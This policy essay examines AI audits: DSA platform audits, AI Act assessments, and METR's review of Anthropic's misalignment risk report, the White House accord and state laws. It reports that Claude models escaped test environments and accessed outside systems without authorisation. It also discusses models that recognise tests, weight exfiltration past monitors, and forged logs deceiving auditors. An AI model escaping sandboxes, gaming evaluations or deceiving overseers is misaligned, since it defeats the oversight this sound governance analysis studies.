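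Defenders of the Act's audits can answer that a partial public record is better than none. The reports show, for instance, that Facebook counts a decision on a complaint as "timely" if it comes within 72 hours, and that it starts suspending people for posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then only for 24 hours. Critics can now dispute these figures. FTI's findings about X also stayed public after X replaced FTI, and Holznagel could criticise the auditors only because their reports were available.

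This answer is convincing as long as someone reads the reports closely and the gaps are easy to see. A journalist or regulator can use a 300-page report that leaves out 14 provisions, but a casual reader may not notice the omissions. A company with a good overall grade can exploit that. Few platforms have had the chance, since 19 of the 23 opinions in 2025 were negative. The greater danger may be that people stop paying attention to negative opinions because most audits produce them.

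### When a conclusion lapses

Audits under the Digital Services Act cover a past period, so their conclusions do not expire. Each audit must start where the last one ended, and the auditor must report a breach even if it lasted only part of the period. By contrast, buyers treat a certificate as a statement about the product on sale today, so the certificate needs an end date.

Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a stand-alone system such as face identification, and up to five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew the certificate after reassessing the system, and can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the fault in time. Surveillance audits between assessments mainly cover the provider's procedures, so they may miss a drop in the model's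 accuracy.

A hiring tool that its provider assesses under the internal control procedure gets no certificate, so the assessment has no expiry date. The provider must repeat it only after a "substantial modification", which under Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for any high-risk system. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn while in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

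The vendor often cannot tell whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the new version, so a vendor that does little testing will discover few substantial modifications. The hiring vendor decides for itself whether a change requires a new assessment. If a notified body has issued a certificate for a system, the provider must report changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body makes that decision.

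### A model that changes every few weeks

A vendor that updates its hiring tool every three weeks releases about 17 versions a year. If each update has a 2 per cent chance of making the tool fail a criterion, the chance of at least one such failure is 29 per cent within a year and 75 per cent within four years. Auditing every version in full is impractical because many audits would take longer than three weeks.

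Small changes can also add up. Suppose the tool's impact ratio for women is 0.92 at the audit and falls by 0.01 with every update. No single update looks substantial, but after 17 updates the ratio is 0.75. A vendor that compares each version only with the previous one may miss the decline, so it should compare each version with the one the auditor examined.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one fails. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, review the system again after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically. For the hiring tool, this could work as follows:

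1. The auditor's report lists the conditions for its conclusion, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.85 on a secret set of test applications and no new source of training data.
2. The vendor submits each new version to the auditor's automated test before release.
3. If the version meets the conditions, the conclusion continues to apply. If not, a public register shows it as suspended until the auditor has investigated.
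4. The auditor repeats the full audit every year, and sooner if the vendor makes a major change, such as building the tool on a different company's language model.

The vendor could include the same limits in its AI Act documentation. Its plan for future changes would then be specific enough for a regulator to check, unlike a general statement that it will retrain the model regularly.

Frequent testing causes false alarms. If the auditor runs 17 tests a year and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspending a sound version, the vendor has a 58 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. Larger test sets would reduce the problem, and the auditor could repeat a failed test on fresh applications before suspending the conclusion. The auditor also has to replace the test cases regularly, because a vendor that sees this many results can gradually adjust its tool to the test.

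Continuous testing may also compromise the auditor's independence. If the vendor relies on the auditor's test to decide whether to release a version, the test becomes one of the vendor's own safeguards, and at the next annual audit the auditor will have to judge how well its own test worked. A different firm should therefore carry out the annual audit or at least review the test.

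## Auditing the safety claims of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers make claims about their models that nobody can recalculate, unlike a hiring vendor's central claim, which is a ratio that an auditor can recompute from the vendor's records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues among other things that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. There are no past catastrophes to count, so an outsider who wants to check this claim has to judge the argument for it.

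### Why these claims are hard to audit

Auditors cannot practically run enough tests to show that disasters would be very rare. Suppose a model would cause a disaster once in every ten million tasks. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than that, an auditor would need about 30 million trials without a disaster, all realistic enough that one could occur. Developers therefore try to show indirectly that the model lacks the ability or inclination to do such harm, or that safeguards would stop it.

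There is no agreed standard for how strong such an argument must be. Each developer writes and can revise its own safety policy, including the thresholds at which it promises to take more care. Anthropic announced new thresholds in its report for two of the three dangers it covered, automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reason to revise a threshold that it set before it understood the danger. But if an auditor reports only that the company is below the new threshold, readers cannot tell whether the models are safer or the threshold is looser, so the auditor should apply the old threshold as well.

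Much of the danger also arises inside the company. Developers use their newest models for their own work, often before the public can, and Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely than harm from its own. Claude models have four times reached the internet from Anthropic's test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), complained that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Both explanations could be partly right, since engineers can misconfigure a test environment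 and a model can choose to exploit the mistake. An auditor would need to examine both the company's procedures and the model to find both faults.

The evidence needed to audit a frontier developer's safety claims is unusually sensitive. A hiring vendor mostly wants to protect applicants' data and its scoring method, whereas competitors may learn how to build a stronger model from a frontier developer's records. Few independent people can interpret those records, because most people with the necessary experience work or have worked for a frontier developer, or have friends at one.

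### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

The most detailed plan for dealing with these difficulties is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI and 47 co-authors published in January 2026. They come from universities, policy institutes, and organisations that evaluate or certify AI, such as METR. Some of these evaluators and certifiers would gain work if developers adopted the plan.

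The paper defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party examination in which the auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep but secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

The audit would cover four categories of risk:

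1. Intentional misuse, for example by someone who uses a model to carry out a cyberattack.
2. Unintended behaviour, such as an agent that pursues the wrong goal or makes errors that damage a user's property.
3. Information security, including theft of a model or of users' data.
4. Emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or chatbots that facilitate self-harm.

The fourth category is the hardest to audit because the harm may appear only across many users over a long time. It is also the easiest to leave out of a contract that mentions only "catastrophic" risk.

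In all four categories, auditors would examine the whole organisation. The paper warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the company. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company's staff use a version without the same training.

The paper's four levels of assurance, which it calls AI Assurance Levels (AALs), differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

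| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | Whether claims about that system hold up, if the information is accurate | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at company-wide risks | Whether the company's practices support its claims | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
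| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Much the same, with fewer assumptions, though not that deception is impossible | No |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods designed to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

A developer might claim that its monitoring would catch an AI agent trying to copy the model to an outside computer. At AAL-1, an auditor might review the company's tests of the monitor and run some more. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview the staff who respond to alerts and look for teams that work without the monitor. An AAL-3 auditor would want to confirm independently which computers the company runs, and an AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out a hidden model or a forged log. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule these out without access that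 a developer would be unlikely to grant.

The levels measure how thoroughly the auditor investigated, so a dangerous company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and receive a very negative report. A developer that advertises "AAL-2" without the auditor's conclusion therefore tells customers very little about safety.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims

On 20 October 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published an outside assessment of part of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material left out of the public version. For this review they did not test the models or examine the company's logs.

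Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout their behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment.

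Anthropic concludes that unnoticed misalignment in its current models is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence: its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers that each line makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so a reviewer has to judge whether the lines are independent enough to support the stronger conclusion. Suppose the reviewer starts with even odds of misalignment and each line alone would divide those odds by four. If the lines are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.4 per cent, but if they all repeat the same information, it falls only to 20 per cent. The lines could overlap heavily if, for instance, models recognise tests and behave well in them. Anthropic lists the possibility that it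 has underestimated such recognition among the limitations of its report.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk. But its reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These conclusions are compatible because METR agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

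This makes the reassurance temporary, because a model that is safe for lack of an ability may be followed by one that has it. When METR's review came out, its conclusion was more than three months behind the models it described, a long time for a company that continually trains new ones. The conclusion also depends on Anthropic's first claim, and Anthropic's report lists as its first limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

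Anthropic withheld some examples from the public report, so the public could not check them. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving them out, since describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But outsiders who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view. METR's review corrected this without revealing the details, and is probably the best example so far of what an outsider with privileged access can add.

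Anthropic could have stopped the correction, because it had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that its feedback led only to minor changes, which did not affect the conclusions.

Anthropic engaged METR, and no regulator had a say in the choice. Donations provide most of METR's funding, and it has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still lose its access if the company stops inviting it.

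### Was it an assurance audit?

Measured against Lam and colleagues' conditions for a criterion audit, the October review falls well short.

| Condition | METR's October review |
|---|---|
| Independent assessor | Partly: METR is a separate organisation, but Anthropic chose it and could veto publication |
| Formal access to the system | No, only to Anthropic's internal report about its systems |
| Criteria public beforehand | No agreed standard for judging whether the argument was strong enough |
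| Definite outcome | A best guess about the risk and a criticism of the argument, without a pass or fail |
| Public result | Yes, without redactions |

The review is closer to scientific peer review, in which experts read a paper and judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion. It seems to fall below even AAL-1 because the reviewers had no independent evidence about any system.

METR found the report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was low. An accountant who found a company's records far from adequate would decline to give an opinion or give an adverse one, without adding that the profit figures were probably right. METR's judgment about the risk was useful because governments and customers have to make decisions before better evidence exists. The danger is that a company will quote only the agreement that the risk was low, or a critic only the finding that the report was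 inadequate. Either quotation would be accurate but incomplete.

Anthropic's report also included a review in which Claude, its own model, examined the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes in reasoning, but it would score 0 for independence under the grading protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* If Claude were misaligned, its review of this subject could not be trusted.

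Gyges (2026) criticises METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

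The most serious of these problems is that Anthropic could end the arrangement after a bad report, which the reviewers' personal integrity could not prevent. Social ties also threaten objectivity, but the field is so small that banning them might leave almost nobody qualified, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that its staff can resist the pressure.

### More access, more redactions

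Five days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

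METR's recent work shows that access to evidence and freedom to publish do not always go together.

| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Internal models and their raw reasoning | No veto |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Two assessments of automated AI research, November | Anthropic's private report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose |

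The pilot gave METR the most freedom to publish, but METR said it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had seen it.

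In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company and an outside reviewer can therefore examine the same private evidence and disagree about whether the company has reached a threshold it set itself.

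Outside review has also changed a developer's argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to change its public report. Better reasoning in a report gives the next reviewer a stronger argument to test, though it does not make the model safer.

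### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino describes four layers of safety checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems without anyone intending it.
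2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

This resembles a conventional company's three lines model, with an external auditor and a board committee added. The committee may matter as much as the auditor, because it can receive unwelcome findings that would otherwise go only to the managers who want to release the model.

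The accord had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| What each company has promised | Date |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
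| Make public a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also odd that the companies will hire auditors a month before their own deadline for completing the standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. Before accepting the job, an accountant following ISAE 3000 would have to decide whether the criteria were suitable. A new auditor could help write the standards in January, but would then have to judge its own work.

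The companies' promises are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also lists "police yourselves" among the terms.

The accord lets the companies decide what independence means, how to handle conflicts of interest, and who is qualified. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The accord's wording supports this criticism, and its phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two quite different jobs. An evaluator might spend a week testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge and never learn whether the company's internal monitoring works.

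Besides METR, Anthropic has named as evaluators SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early discussions with several others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic says that an evaluator should neither own shares in the company it evaluates nor depend on it financially or operationally. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to help large businesses adopt Claude. Unless Anthropic keeps the two relationships separate, Accenture will be assessing the safety of a product that it also helps to sell. Under the EU's rules for platform auditors, this possible conflict of interest would at least come up before the work began, whereas the accord has no test of independence.

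Evaluators need more than access to produce comparable results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. If METR evaluates one company and another evaluator uses different tests on a second, readers cannot tell from the results which company is safer.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act has no notified-body procedure for general-purpose models as such and does not explicitly require outside evaluation, though the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

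Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, which goes further than the Act. There are two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call, and found none. The second exception accounts for the shortage of qualified evaluators but gives developers little reason to help end it.

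The code calls mainly for outside tests of the model. For the company's processes, it calls for an internal audit function or something equivalent, with external assurance "as appropriate". A signatory could therefore comply without any outside check on how it monitors its own use of a model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

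California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an outside audit. Large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law allows them to use none. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives California's attorney general a reason to check whether the framework is accurate. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

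The company also writes the framework itself. Calvin objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Even if California had kept the audits, an auditor who checked Anthropic against that framework might have had nothing to report about internal use, where Anthropic sees most of the danger.

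New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. As later amended, it largely resembles California's law, requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but not to undergo an outside audit. It adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, whose staff could in time develop the expertise to question what companies publish.

Congress has passed no law on the subject. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

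| Law or proposal | Outside assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | None required, but developers must disclose any they use | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | None required | In force from January 2027 |
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |
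| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations under a new regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would come closest to the conformity assessment that the EU requires for face identification, since a developer could not release an advanced model on the basis of its own assurances alone. The SAFE AI Act would be more like bank supervision, in which officials work inside the institution. Amodei made the same comparison when he proposed embedded evaluators in September. It fits government evaluators much better than METR, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

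### Should audits of frontier developers be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory audits is that a voluntary system works least well for the companies that most need auditing. Anthropic allowed METR to publish an embarrassing review, but a developer with worse results would have more reason to veto publication or not hire an auditor at all. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, have not signed the accord.

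Opponents can object that the standards are immature, which is a good argument against certifying that a model is safe but a much weaker one against auditing facts. If a law required a pass or a fail today, auditors would probably measure the company against its own definitions, as EY did with Facebook. But an auditor can already establish which models a company uses internally and how much of their activity its monitors cover. An outsider would have needed only a list of Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and permission to check each one, to notice that they lacked the company's biological weapons filters. That check would not have required a settled theory of catastrophic risk.

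A compulsory audit could also falsely reassure customers, who may assume that a model with an audit report is safe, as some employers do with hiring tools. METR's October review could be misread this way. Auditors could reduce this danger by stating how good the evidence is before estimating the risk, and a law could forbid companies to advertise one without the other. Some readers would still notice only that the risk was rated "low", but they already see that rating in the company's own report, where no auditor tells them that the argument behind it is inadequate.

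The security objection is stronger for some kinds of access than for others. Giving six auditors company laptops adds little risk at a firm with thousands of employees. An audit firm that holds secrets from every leading developer is a more attractive target for spies, and developers may fear that its staff will carry ideas from one to another. Audit firms could reasonably keep the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and use separate teams for competing developers. But security is a poor reason to let the developer alone decide what the public may read. A regulator with access to the full report could settle disputes over redactions.

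Money should not be a serious obstacle for the largest developers. Suppose a team of 20 specialists costs $10 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and 0.02 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Desai makes a fair point that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers, and partly for this reason *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes lighter requirements for most developers than for the leading ones. Finding qualified people is harder than finding the money. If all six signatories wanted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 evaluators who understand frontier models, and six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size.

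*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends encouraging audits through government purchasing and by clarifying whether insurance covers AI risks. Both could help while the supply of auditors grows, and neither requires Congress to agree on a safety standard. They would work best on companies that sell to governments and other cautious buyers, but would do little about models that a company uses only internally, since those have no outside buyers.

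The objections therefore support a narrow mandate rather than no mandate. A law could start with the few largest developers and require an outside auditor to verify specific facts about their models, safeguards and tests, including those for internal use. The auditor could also give an opinion on the overall risk, but without a pass mark until experts know better where to set one. The company should have no veto, and the regulator should see everything.

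Government evaluators could audit developers' safety claims, and a company could not dismiss them. But they would answer to an administration that may want the company to release its model quickly, or may be in a dispute with it. A regulator would be harder for the company or the administration to control if it appointed auditors from several outside organisations and had to publish its reasons whenever it overruled them.
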